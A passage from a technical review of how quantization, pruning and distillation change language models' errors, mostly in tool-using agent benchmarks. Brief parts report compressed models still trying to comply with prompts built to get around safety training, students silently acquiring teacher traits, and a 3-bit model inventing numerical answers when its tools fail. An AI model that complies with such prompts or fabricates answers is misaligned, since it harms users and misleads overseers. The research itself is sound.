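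Greedy decoding can hide an inherited error because it always takes the student's top choice, and an error that the student makes one time in five is not its top choice. The Qwen3 students' greedy outputs remained almost perfectly valid, while their sampled outputs contained the error at the teacher's rate. A test that uses greedy decoding, like the one by Jang and colleagues, could therefore miss such a failure in a distilled agent.

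A teacher can also steer a student towards mistakes that the teacher wouldn't make itself. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared the distillation losses of right and wrong answers that a student had written to the same question. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the wrong answer had the lower loss for 35% of prompts in one mathematics set and 66% in SuperGPQA, a set of knowledge questions. With an 8B teacher, the figures were 36% and 60%, so using a larger teacher didn't solve the problem. The loss adds up over the whole answer, so differences in length may explain part of these results. Zhan and colleagues also tuned some teachers to be bad for distillation. Those teachers still performed well on the tasks but their students collapsed, so the students' failures can't have been copied from the teachers' own answers.

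### Traits that the training text never mentions

Developers can filter a teacher's visible mistakes out of the training text, but a student may still pick up some of the teacher's habits. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud's team told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. The text never mentioned cats, but a student fine-tuned on it sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

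Cloud and colleagues explained this through shared starting weights. If teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also reports that the two must share starting weights, and that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text removes the effect. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect in base models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures. It seems safest to assume that shared starting weights make transfer more likely but aren't required.

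If so, a pruned copy of the teacher is more likely to inherit the teacher's failures than a small model from another family. Dhoka and colleagues filtered the teacher's answers when they healed their pruned models. Filtering removes visible errors but might not remove a tendency behind them.

These studies mostly measure preferences, though, and a preference for a particular animal is very different from a tool-call error. They also compare the student with itself before distillation, which can show that a trait is new to the student but not how closely it matches the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can make related but different traits more likely in the student. If failures transferred the same way, a student could acquire one that its teacher doesn't have.

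### Too little text, repeated too often

The distillation experiments of Cheng and colleagues show damage that probably has little to do with the teacher's failures. They tuned existing Gemma-3 models on worked answers from a commercial model and measured how much each student's loss changed from its starting value. Every student trained on about 200,000 tokens of answers, drawn either from a small pool of text that it saw about twelve times or from a pool with nine times as much independent text.

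| Gemma-3 student | Change in question-answering loss, small pool (nats per token) | Probability of a correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | +0.29 | divided by 1.3 |
| 1 billion | +2.55 | divided by 13 |
| 4 billion | +4.85 | divided by 128 |

With the larger pool, all three students improved by roughly one nat, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The last column gives the equivalent change in the geometric mean probability.

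The teacher and the amount of training were the same in both conditions, so the teacher's errors probably didn't cause the difference. More likely, the students memorised a small set of answers and became worse at everything else. Human-written text repeated twelve times might well do the same damage. The experiment didn't test this, so it can't separate the effect of distillation from that of fine-tuning in general.

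The gain from more text also depended on the question set. On two other question-answering sets, MuSiQue and TriviaQA, more text reduced the damage, but the students remained worse than before distillation. Doubling the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.0001 made the increase in loss on mathematics and code about ten times larger.

In a separate check, distilled students with lower question-answering loss gave no more exactly correct answers than the models they started from, partly because the students didn't stop writing. When Cheng and colleagues included an end marker in the training targets, the students stopped properly again and the Gemma student gave more correct answers. The failure to stop came from the format of the training text rather than from the teacher.

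None of these figures shows which individual questions a student loses. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) comes closer by sampling 256 answers per question before and after distillation. A student that gained new knowledge from its teacher improved on questions of every difficulty, including ones it had almost never solved. A student that learned only the teacher's way of reasoning improved on the easier questions but often got worse at the hardest. It was already failing most of those, so this looks more like an amplification of existing failures than a new kind of failure, although the changes again go in a consistent direction.

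### Reasoning students copy the habits more easily than the skill

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tuned existing Qwen models on about 800,000 examples from its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. *ReJump* (2025) mapped the steps in such students' solutions to mathematics problems and number puzzles. In most cases, the students reasoned more like the teacher than like the base model they started from. They checked their work more often, as the teacher does, but they also inherited its tendencies to overthink and to forget earlier steps. Their individual attempts succeeded less often than the base model's, but they solved more problems because they tried a larger and more varied set of solutions.

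This is fairly good evidence of inheritance because it compares the student with both the teacher and the student before distillation. But it doesn't control for the effect of reasoning training itself. Any model that learns to write long solutions might start to overthink, no matter where the examples came from.

On other measures, students don't move closer to their teacher. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.32 between students' and teachers' patterns of response after distillation, compared with 0.39 for the base models, though the drop isn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). It also measures how closely the difficulty of problems for the models matches their difficulty for people. This correlation fell from 0.53 in the base models to 0.34 in the distilled students, even though the teacher's was 0.64.

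A student can imitate its teacher's self-correction without reconsidering its answer. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) gives examples in which the 32-billion-parameter student writes "Wait..." and then keeps its first guess. The student sometimes did worse than the base model on questions that depend on recalling facts. This false self-correction may be the student's own failure, acquired by imitating a teacher for whom reconsidering often works.

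Students can also do badly on material that the teacher's text doesn't cover. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on writing long logical formulas in a strict syntax. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 50.8%, compared with 69.9% for Qwen2.5-Instruct of the same size. The paper suggests that the examples from the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, included few such tasks. However, the instruct model isn't a clean control, because it had different training and wasn't the student's starting point.

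### A 7B model and the 11B model it came from

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* provides the closest comparison of a tool-using agent with its compressed version, using the Polish weather benchmark PolAgentBench. The table compares Bielik-11B with Bielik-Minitron-7B, its pruned and distilled version, at 8 bits, where neither model shows the collapse seen at 2 bits.

| Test | Bielik-11B | Bielik-Minitron-7B |
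|---|---|---|
| All 67 tasks | 0.806 | 0.448 |
| All 67 tasks, with one attempt to repair a malformed step | 0.806 | 0.567 |
| Chains of three tools, in English | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Four calls with an ordering trap | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Four calls without the trap, strict format | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Four calls without the trap, format errors forgiven | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The 11B failed 13 tasks and the 7B failed 37, so at least 24 of the smaller model's failures were on tasks that the larger one solved. Many of these failures came from misformatted tool calls. The benchmark requires each call to have `call_tool` in the "action" field and the tool's name in the "tool" field. In the three-tool chains, the 7B did this correctly for the first two tools. For the third, it put the tool's name in the "action" field, and the benchmark rejected the call. A program that rewrote such calls turned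 five of the six failures into successes.

This error may not be a new failure, because the 11B may have the same tendency and rarely show it. The study reports that the 11B does not make the error, but that finding covers only greedy runs at 8 bits. In the one sampled 8-bit run where the 11B solved only 8 tasks, it failed mainly because of malformed calls. At 4 bits, it also left the required wrapper off some calls in at least one task. The six chains also contain only three different prompts.

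The ordering trap uses a tool that lists nearby cities, but not in order of distance. The task tells the agent to take the first city on the list, and an agent can fail by assuming that this city is the nearest. The 7B solved none of the six tasks at any of the four precisions tested. The 11B solved all six at 8 bits, none at 4 and five at 3, so it was not reliable on these tasks either. A failure may not mean that the agent made the wrong assumption about distance. On similar four-tool chains in the main test, the 7B typically used up its eight steps without giving a final answer.

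The models also failed in different ways when their scores were similar. In another test, they had to average two temperatures from a list of four without using tools. The 11B solved one of ten tasks and the 7B solved none. The 11B used no tools but usually averaged all four temperatures, while the 7B called tools in every task.

These differences can't show what distillation did, because the 7B also lost a third of its parameters and then had its own further training. The developers pruned it from the base version of the 11B, before instruction training, but the benchmark tested the instruction-trained version. Tool use depends heavily on that later training, which the two models didn't share. To isolate distillation, someone would have to distill one copy of the pruned model and retrain another on ordinary text, give both the same later training, and compare their errors by type.

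## What do studies that compare the methods directly find?

There is no natural way to decide when a model with 4-bit weights, a half-pruned model and a distilled student are equally compressed. Researchers can match methods on file size, speed, perplexity or weight error, and which method looks better can depend on that choice.

A few of von Rad and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3.1-8B show the problem. SmoothQuant rounds the weights and the vectors that pass through the layers to 8 bits. 2:4 pruning zeroes two weights in every group of four, a pattern that lets some hardware run faster. NVIDIA made Minitron-Width by pruning the original model to narrower layers and then distilling it.

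| Version | File size (GB) | Tokens per second | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 14.96 | 41,498 | 61.4 | 76.8 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 8.50 | 55,109 | 58.8 | 73.1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5.40 | 38,150 | 61.2 | 73.3 |
| Wanda, 50% | 14.96 | 42,337 | 40.6 | 19.5 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 14.96 | 71,194 | 27.6 | 4.4 |
| Minitron-Width | 8.50 | 68,595 | 58.0 | 51.6 |

Minitron-Width looks badly damaged when compared with the SmoothQuant model, which takes up the same space but scores 21 points higher on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. However, it scores 47 points higher than the 2:4 pruned model, which runs at roughly the same speed. Matching the methods on the effort they require would change the comparison again, because NVIDIA's training run took an estimated 120 hours on a large cluster, while Wanda pruned the model in 41 seconds.

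Comparing methods at equal perplexity or equal weight error also has problems. Kennedy and Kennedy compared SVD with pruning at similar perplexity, but their SVD models had saved almost no space. The two-by-two example matrix showed that the same weight error can cause different amounts of damage.

The choice matters less when one method saves more memory and also loses less accuracy. A model with half its weights pruned needs about 9 bits per weight even in an efficient format, and the 4-bit AWQ model scores 54 points higher on GSM8K. Pruning fewer weights would narrow the accuracy gap but make the pruned model even larger.

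### Half the layers, the same exam score

Von Rad and colleagues used more than 40 datasets, covering knowledge, reasoning, other languages, instruction following and several kinds of reliability. The next table compares AWQ with Minitron-Depth, which NVIDIA made by removing half of Llama's layers and then distilling.

| Test | Original | AWQ, 4-bit | Minitron-Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 61.4 | 61.2 | 60.9 |
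| Exam questions in 14 languages | 56.0 | 54.2 | 42.8 |
| Questions about social groups (BBQ) | 79.2 | 76.1 | 44.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.8 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 30.2 | 22.0 | 5.6 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 28.3 | 28.3 | 14.0 |

The three models score about the same on MMLU, but the AWQ model does much better than Minitron-Depth on the other tests. Its file is also a third smaller, though Minitron-Depth generates text twice as fast. AWQ still lowered the model's MATH-500 score by over a quarter. Minitron's low instruction-following score may have more than one cause, because the student's later training may differ from its parent's.

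The two Minitron models went through the same distillation procedure and are almost the same size. The one with fewer layers scores 3 points higher on MMLU and 22 points lower on GSM8K. The lower GSM8K score fits the evidence from layer removal, where mathematics was among the first skills to decline.

Von Rad and colleagues describe a "knowledge bias" in which compressed models keep most of their factual recall but lose more of their reasoning, multilingual and instruction-following ability. Part of this bias appears because correct guesses count as retained knowledge. After 2:4 pruning with Wanda, Llama scores 27.6 on MMLU, where guessing would score 25, yet its overall knowledge retention is 61%. With the correction for guessing that Dhoka and colleagues used, its MMLU retention is 7%. For the version with half its weights removed at any position, the correction lowers MMLU retention from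 66% to 43%. Minitron-Depth, the distilled model, retains 99% with or without the correction. The bias is therefore strong in the distilled model but smaller than it looks in the pruned ones.

In pruned models, the bias also depends on the method's sample texts, which usually come from the web. When von Rad and colleagues gave SparseGPT mathematics and science questions instead, the half-pruned Llama's GSM8K score rose from 36.9 to 55, and its knowledge scores held up. The same change did not significantly improve quantized models. This supports the prediction that pruning first damages skills that the sample texts leave out. However, the new samples included GSM8K problems, so the result doesn't show what happens to skills missing from the samples.

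The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. Removing half of Qwen-2.5-7B's weights with Wanda lowered its GSM8K score from 86.7 to 75.8, a far smaller drop than Llama's.

Quantization clearly leads on capability tests, but the order of the methods can change on reliability tests. Pruning half the weights with Wanda kept all of the safety score on Llama but only 77% on Qwen. AWQ kept all of the fairness score on Qwen but only 68% on Llama, where Wanda kept 85%. Across 17 pairs of model and method, the share of performance a model kept had almost no correlation with the share of safety it kept (−0.04), and no significant correlation with fairness or privacy.

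### Agent skills under quantization and pruning

Dong and colleagues tested agent skills in 15 models. By their summary, 4-bit quantization lowered performance by 1–3% in tool use and workflow generation (breaking a task into an ordered plan), and by 10–15% in what they call real-world applications, such as text games, simulated science experiments and database queries. Removing half the weights usually lowered performance more.

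The table shows part of the tool-use test for Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered either in plain text or in JSON.

| Skill | 16-bit | AWQ | GPTQ | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, text | 95.0 | 95.0 | 80.5 | 68.2 | 56.3 |
| Following instructions, JSON | 53.3 | 53.3 | 75.7 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| Planning, JSON | 66.7 | 69.8 | 72.8 | 32.6 | 68.2 |
| Retrieving a tool, JSON | 72.1 | 72.0 | 74.7 | 65.2 | 55.6 |
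| Reviewing a result | 74.1 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 64.3 | 67.8 |
| All skills | 70.0 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 62.3 | 62.2 |

GPTQ seems to have barely changed the model's overall score, but the model lost 14.5 points on one kind of instruction and gained 22.4 on the other. The models pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT have the same number of weights left and nearly the same overall score, but Wanda halved the planning score, which SparseGPT left intact, and SparseGPT did more harm to tool retrieval.

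The real-world tests show a similar pattern. In a simple average over five environments, the 16-bit Qwen made 26.5% progress towards its goals, compared with 26.6% for AWQ, 24.0% for GPTQ, 21.0% for SparseGPT and 18.8% for Wanda. With AWQ, progress rose from 8% to 20% in text adventures but fell from 27% to 17% in the science experiments. There were only 20 adventure environments and 90 science ones, so luck may explain some of these changes.

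Dong and colleagues also report severe damage from distillation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.6 on tool use and made 1% progress on a set of planning games, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0 and made 33% progress. However, the distilled model's teacher was DeepSeek-R1, not Qwen2.5-7B, and the distilled model is no smaller than Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison suggests that training on another model's reasoning can damage a student's agent skills, but it doesn't measure how much a student loses relative to its teacher.

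Some of the uncompressed baselines look unreliable. The 16-bit Mistral-7B scored 25.7 on tool use, while a version with half its weights removed scored 39.7. On questions that draw on several documents, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.8 and its 4-bit GPTQ version scored 54.5. Rounding the weights can't have given the model this ability, so the original probably failed for a simpler reason, such as the format of its answers. In addition, three versions of Mistral quantized in different ways have identical scores in every column, which is hard to explain by chance.

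More importantly for the conjecture, these tests score capabilities without listing which items each model fails, so they can't show whether a halved planning score comes from old mistakes or new ones. Dong and colleagues come closest to the underlying mechanism by comparing how quantized and original versions of Phi-3.5 rank the most likely next tokens. The rankings agreed less for the top three tokens than for the top ten. That fits the idea that quantization reorders close candidates, though a rank correlation over three items is noisier than one over ten anyway.

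### A slope under pruning, a step under quantization

Cheng and colleagues compared pruning and quantization on twelve public models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and later added two more. They pruned by magnitude and quantized by simple rounding, with one step size per matrix row. They measured how much the loss on reference answers rose in mathematics, code and question answering. A rise of one nat divides the typical probability of a correct token by 2.7.

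The table gives the rise in nats for five of the models, in the order mathematics / code / question answering.

| Model | 30% of weights removed | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 / −0.09 / −0.79 | 0.13 / 0.19 / 0.39 | 10.7 / 11.9 / 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.83 / 1.47 / 0.24 | 0.72 / 0.50 / −0.27 | 21.7 / 19.2 / 15.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.04 / 4.69 / 3.59 | 0.33 / 0.23 / −0.67 | 18.5 / 17.2 / 16.1 |
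| Muse-30B | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.20 | 1.58 / 2.06 / −0.11 | 11.1 / 11.2 / 8.4 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 0.01 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.7 / 1.2 / 0.4 |

Under pruning, the loss in mathematics and code grows smoothly at first. If $r$ is the share of weights removed and $A$ is the rise in loss at 30%, the growth is roughly

$$\Delta L \approx A\left(\frac{r}{0.3}\right)^{\gamma}$$

For mathematics, Cheng and colleagues fitted $\gamma = 3.75$ on small Pythia models, so doubling the share removed multiplies the damage by about 13. The same exponent describes Gemma-3-4B fairly well. Scaled from the model's measured rise of 0.83 at 30%, the formula gives 0.18 at 20% (measured 0.15), 2.4 at 40% (measured 2.2) and 5.6 at 50% (measured 7.0). At 60%, the formula gives 11, but the measured rise is 20.

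The "cliff" here is the first tested pruning level at which the mathematics loss has risen by at least one nat. Qwen3 and Gemma models reach it with 30 to 60% of their weights removed, while OLMo-3-32B reaches it only at 80%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Gemma-3-27B reaches the cliff at a lower pruning level than Gemma-3-12B.

Under quantization, the loss rises more abruptly. At 8 and 6 bits, every model's loss stays within 0.01 nats of the original. At 4 bits, the increase ranges from almost nothing to about two nats. At 3 bits, twelve of the fourteen models collapse, with increases of 4.6 to 28 nats. In tests on the Pythia models, the increase at 3 bits grew with the number of weights that shared a step size, while the increases at 4 and 5 bits stayed near zero. The point at which the loss jumps therefore depends on the quantization recipe as well as the bit width.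 Better quantizers may also move it, since Zhou and colleagues found that 3-bit Llama-3.1-8B still performed a recognisable version of the original computation.

Neither pruning nor quantization is consistently more harmful at these settings. Removing 30% of the weights damages Gemma-3-27B far more than 4-bit rounding does, but 4-bit rounding does more damage to Muse-30B. The choice of algorithm matters just as much. Removing half of Gemma-3-4B's weights raises its mathematics loss by 7.0 nats with magnitude pruning and by 0.48 nats with Wanda, although part of the gap arises because Wanda left the model's vocabulary matrices unpruned. The result of comparing pruning with quantization therefore depends largely on which pruning algorithm and which quantizer are used.

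The order in which capabilities suffer also differs between model families. In the Qwen3 models, question answering is the least damaged capability before the cliff, and its loss often falls. In the Gemma models, it is usually the most damaged at the mildest pruning levels. A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better answers, though. Cheng and colleagues checked four pruned versions of OLMo-3-32B whose question-answering loss had fallen, and none got more answers exactly right than the unpruned model.

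They also compared the methods at equal storage, using seventeen budgets for each of four models. For mathematics and code, no alternative beat the best quantized version by more than 0.047 nats. For question answering, a smaller distilled student was nearly always the best choice, and always choosing a quantized model instead raised the loss by 0.41 to 1.84 nats. This advantage may come more from practice than from compression, because the students had trained on a teacher's answers to similar multi-step questions. The students' lower loss did not lead to more exactly correct answers, and heavy reuse of training text could reverse their advantage in loss.

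### Failed answers that look like better safety

A score can also improve because a model has become less capable. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on prompts meant to get around their safety training, and used another model to rate how harmful the answers were. The study used 4-bit quantization, pruning of 25% of the weights, and compression of the key-value cache, the model's memory of earlier tokens as it writes.

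After compression, the harmfulness ratings usually fell for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Yang and colleagues separated refusals from failed attempts and found that refusals had rarely increased. The compressed models still tried to comply but more often failed to produce a usable answer. For the third model, QwQ-32B, the ratings mostly rose under quantization and pruning. It also had fewer failed attempts and did slightly better on a set of mathematics problems.

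Yang and colleagues conclude that lower harmfulness ratings mostly reflect lost reasoning ability. The evidence is strongest for cache compression, which doesn't alter the weights and produced by far the largest falls in both harmfulness and reasoning scores. With quantization and pruning, most of the changes were small, and each set had only 50 prompts. Still, a similar effect could partly explain why the half-pruned Llama tested by von Rad and colleagues kept its full safety score while losing three-quarters of its GSM8K score.

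Separating refusals from failed attempts gives more information than a single rating, but the categories are too broad to show whether a failed attempt contains a new kind of mistake.

### Do the methods hit the same weak points?

The direct comparisons allow an indirect test of the conjecture. The original model determines which answers are close calls, so if every compression method only changed the outcome of close calls at random, different methods should do the most harm to the same skills of a given model.

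Pruning, low-rank compression and distillation often damage language models differently from quantization. Llama lost 34% of its MMLU score and 27% of its instruction-following score when half its weights were removed with Wanda. Minitron-Depth lost 1% of its MMLU score and 51% of its instruction-following score. In Qwen3-4B, removing 30% of the weights lowered the question-answering loss and left mathematics unchanged, while 4-bit rounding hurt question answering more than mathematics or code.

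This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the conjecture. The margin argument was meant for mild damage, and half-pruned and half-depth models are damaged much more than that. Minitron's long distillation could also have restored its knowledge after pruning. The Qwen3 result is based on only 64 questions per capability and a loss that doesn't track correct answers well. A fairer test would compare the methods on one model, at settings where each method lowers accuracy by only a point or two.

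Accuracy scores also give a minimum for the share of a compressed model's failures that are on problems the original solved. On GSM8K, the original Llama failed 23% of the problems and Minitron-Depth failed 70%, so at least two-thirds of Minitron-Depth's failures were on problems that the original had solved. For AWQ, the minimum is 13%. Only reading the wrong answers would show whether the compressed models also fail in ways the original did not.

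None of these four studies applies quantization, pruning, low-rank compression and distillation to the same model and records the individual errors. Von Rad and colleagues cover three of the methods, but their Minitron students combine pruning with distillation. Their Low-Rank Clone model, despite its name, is also a pruned and distilled student, not a truncated SVD. Llama-3.1-8B would be a convenient model for the missing experiment because AWQ, Wanda and Minitron versions already exist. The remaining work would be to make an SVD version, run all the versions on the same agent tasks, and sort the failed calls by type.

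## Why can an agent's score stay flat while its errors multiply?

A task with many steps can either magnify small errors or hide them. If a task takes 50 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes $0.99^{50}$, or 61%, of such tasks. If compression lowered its accuracy per step to 98%, it would finish only 36%.

Retries can eliminate most of that loss. If both agents notice every error and get one independent second try, they finish 99.5% and 98.0% of the tasks, a gap of 1.5 points. If they repair only 55% of their errors, they finish 80% and 64%, and much of the gap returns.

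How much a retry helps depends on the kind of error. A call to a missing tool produces an error message and changes nothing else, but a false belief is harder to undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can pick up a false assumption from a retrieved text, keep it in memory and then act on it in a way that no checkpoint can reverse. The system in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier state, because early errors can spread through both.

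### What a ten-error budget hides

τ²-bench ends an episode after ten failed tool calls. To see what such a limit hides, take two agents that each make ten independent calls, one failing 20% of the time and the other 38%. Neither can make more than ten errors, so a budget of ten doesn't separate them. With a budget of five, 99% of the first agent's episodes and 87% of the second's stay within the limit. With a budget of two, the figures are 68% and 20%.

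The failure rates in this example are close to those of Gemma-4-31B in the telecom domain, where its calls to the customer's tools became far more common at 4 bits. Jang and colleagues report these figures for its 456 episodes at each precision:

| | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool calls per episode | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| All tool calls per episode | 7.29 | 9.43 |
| Recovery rate after a failure | 55% | 55% |
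| Episodes that used up the error budget | 5 | 46 |
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% |

To find out what a stricter limit would do, they defined the surviving success rate:

$$S(K) = \frac{\text{episodes that succeeded with at most } K \text{ failed calls}}{\text{all episodes}}$$

$S(10)$ is the ordinary score. The 4-bit agent trails the 16-bit agent by 1.3 points at $K=10$, 7.5 at $K=5$ and 16.7 at $K=2$. Reducing the limit on failed calls from ten to two lowers the 16-bit agent's score by 10 points and the 4-bit agent's by 25. So about 46 of the 16-bit agent's 304 successful episodes contained three or more failed calls, compared with about 114 of the 4-bit agent's 298.

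In the other nine combinations of model and domain, the gap never widened by more than 0.2 points. That fits the explanation, since quantization added few errors there. But quantization added many errors in only one combination, so the evidence that the gap widens when errors multiply comes from a single case.

Jang and colleagues computed $S(K)$ from finished episodes and didn't rerun the agents. If the agent isn't told about the limit, a rerun should give nearly the same result, because the agent would behave the same way until the limit stopped it. Telling it about the limit might change its behaviour. The logs also can't show what would happen under a looser limit, because nobody knows how the 46 stopped episodes would have continued.

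$S(K)$ counts every failed call as equally bad, which few real deployments would. A phone company might tolerate ten calls to a missing tool but not one refund to the wrong account. The 16.7-point gap is therefore the loss the extra errors would cause under a strict rule that weights them all equally.

The ten-error limit also did more damage than the flat score shows. At 4 bits it stopped 41 more episodes, 9% of the total, and all 46 stopped episodes scored zero. Yet the overall score fell by only 1.3 points. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent would probably have failed many of those episodes anyway. Gains on other episodes may have offset some of the remaining losses.

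The 4-bit agent's failures are also not independent, unlike those in the ten-call example. At a 38% failure rate, ten independent calls would all fail in about one episode in 16,000. The 4-bit agent used up its budget in one episode in ten, because episodes vary in length and the agent often repeats a rejected call.

PolAgentBench, the benchmark of Polish weather tasks, is much stricter. According to *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, an agent fails a task if the parser rejects any step, even if the agent recovers and passes every other check. Bielik-11B failed 19 of the 67 tasks at 3 bits, five of them only because the parser rejected a step. Counting those five as passes would raise its score from 72% to 79%.

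### Does preventing the errors raise the score?

If the 4-bit agent fails some tasks because of failed calls, preventing those calls should raise its score. Jang and colleagues tested this with a repair prompt. A program checks each tool call before it reaches the benchmark. When the call names a missing tool or has invalid arguments, the program shows the agent the error and asks for a corrected call, up to three times.

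With this help, the 4-bit Gemma's failed calls fell from 3.64 to 0.21 per episode, and no episode used up its budget. Its score rose by 5.9 points to 71.3%, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 10.8 points for the gain.

Across five telecom models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, the same repair loop did not significantly change the score in any of the other fourteen combinations. The Qwen models made few failed calls to begin with, and their scores moved by at most 2.4 points. At 4 bits, the loop cut the mixture-of-experts Gemma's calls to missing tools from 882 to 217, but the model's score fell by 4.2 points, which is within the noise. Those errors were probably not why it failed tasks.

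These results support the claim that failed calls hurt the dense Gemma at 4 bits, but they don't establish that repair helps a quantized model more than the original. The 16-bit Gemma gained 2.2 points from repair, and the 3.7-point difference between the two gains has an interval from −3.2 to 10.7, which includes zero.

The repair loop gives the agent a chance to choose a better call, but it also keeps rejected calls from using up the error budget. In the one repaired episode that Jang and colleagues print, the loop rejected eight attempts, and the benchmark recorded no tool-name errors. The drop to 0.21 failed calls therefore leaves out rejected attempts, and the model may still have chosen the wrong tool quite often. Counting those attempts against the budget would show how much of the gain comes from better calls.

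### Recovery rates can compare different tasks

Jang and colleagues conclude from the two 55% figures that quantization doesn't weaken recovery. That may be too strong, because the rate covers only episodes with at least one failed call, and the 4-bit agent has more of those. Some are probably easier episodes that the original agent got through without an error.

Suppose the original agent makes errors in 200 difficult episodes and still succeeds in 110 of them, or 55%. The 4-bit agent makes errors in the same 200 episodes but succeeds in only 90, or 45%. It also makes errors in 100 easier episodes and succeeds in 75 of them. In total, it succeeds in 165 of the 300 episodes where it makes errors, which is again 55%, even though it recovers less often in the difficult ones.

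Hu encountered this problem in the October 2026 comparison of 8-bit and 4-bit Llama and Qwen agents, which covered twenty tasks and five prompts. Each version first attempted every task with all tools working. Hu then repeated the tasks that version had passed, but made one tool call fail once, so that trying again would work.

There are three reasonable ways to compare the versions: scoring each on the tasks it passed, scoring both on the tasks they both passed, or scoring both on all twenty and counting any first-stage failure as a failed task. Hu also scored the logs under two rules. The tolerant rule accepts an unevaluated expression as an answer, while the strict rule requires a plain number and correctly formatted output throughout.

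For Llama under the tersest prompt, the 8-bit version's advantage over the 4-bit version was:

| Tasks compared | Tolerant scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Those each version passed | −17.5 points | −42.9 points |
| Those both versions passed | 0 | −33.3 |
| All twenty | +28.3 | −15.0 |

Under tolerant scoring, the 8-bit version passed 19 of the 20 tasks when nothing broke, and on those 19 it recovered 82.5% of the time on average. The 4-bit version passed only ten and always recovered. Both always recovered on the nine tasks that both had passed, so the 8-bit version's lower average comes entirely from the ten tasks that the 4-bit version had failed. Over all 20 tasks, the 8-bit version succeeds 78% of the time and the 4-bit version 50%.

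Neither precision scored consistently higher. On shared tasks with tolerant scoring, 8-bit Llama's advantage ranged from 0 to 20.2 points across the five prompts, while 8-bit Qwen scored higher under some prompts and lower under others. On all twenty tasks, 8-bit Llama led under every prompt with tolerant scoring, but not under every prompt with strict scoring. The shared sets contained between 4 and 20 tasks, all from two similar templates, so the size of these effects may differ on other tasks.

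One of Hu's additional tests shows that a score can improve as a model's behaviour gets worse. Under the original prompt, 8-bit Llama recovered from 83% of temporary tool failures and correctly reported 53% of permanent ones. At 3 bits, it recovered from 53% of temporary failures but correctly reported 89% of permanent ones, so it would have scored higher on a benchmark containing only permanent failures. The two versions had passed different sets of tasks, but a model that gives up sooner would produce both changes. This tendency was clearer under another prompt, where the 3-bit version recovered from none of 32 temporary failures and reported 31 of them as permanent.

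*ReflectPO* (2026) reports much lower recovery than Jang and colleagues. In that study, another model judged runs by Qwen3-8B and marked every explicit error. On τ²-bench, 96% of the runs contained at least one error, and later steps corrected only 19% of errors overall. Qwen3-8B is much smaller than Gemma-4-31B, and the two studies measure recovery differently. The judge can mark a bad decision that produces no error message. Its rate also covers individual steps, while an episode can succeed with some errors uncorrected.

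### Averaging hides damage in single-turn tests too

Jang and colleagues argue that multi-turn tool use can expose damage that single-turn accuracy misses. But their multi-turn score didn't show the damage either, and they found it by reading the logs. The studies of flipped answers showed that reading single-turn results item by item also reveals a lot. Averaging therefore hides some of the damage, however many turns the test has.

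In the telecom results, for example, Qwen-3.6-35B and Qwen-3.5-27B have the same score as each other at each precision, with 448 successes in 456 episodes at 16 bits and 439 at 4 bits. At 16 bits, each model failed eight episodes and their outcomes differ in 16, so they have no failed episode in common. At 4 bits, each failed 17 and their outcomes differ in 32, so they have only one in common.

The dense Gemma's results on individual tasks also changed, even though its overall score stayed flat. Its 4-bit version did worse than the original on 33 tasks, better on 26 and equally well on 55. Some of those changes would also appear if the original were run again, so they can't all count as damage.

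Still, some kinds of damage appear only when the model has to continue after its own mistakes. A single-turn test can catch a wrong tool call but stops before the model sees the error message. Hu's 2-bit Llama formatted every call correctly in 102 of 120 episodes with no injected failures. It would have done well on a test of call format, but it usually repeated one call until it ran out of steps.

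A multi-turn test can also show what a model does when it never gets the information it needs. In the test with permanent failures, the 3-bit Llama invented a numerical answer in 3 of 38 episodes (8%), while the 8-bit version did so in none of 47. This is too little evidence to conclude that the failure is new in the 3-bit version. Even if the episodes were independent, the 8-bit result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, which is close to the 8% observed at 3 bits.

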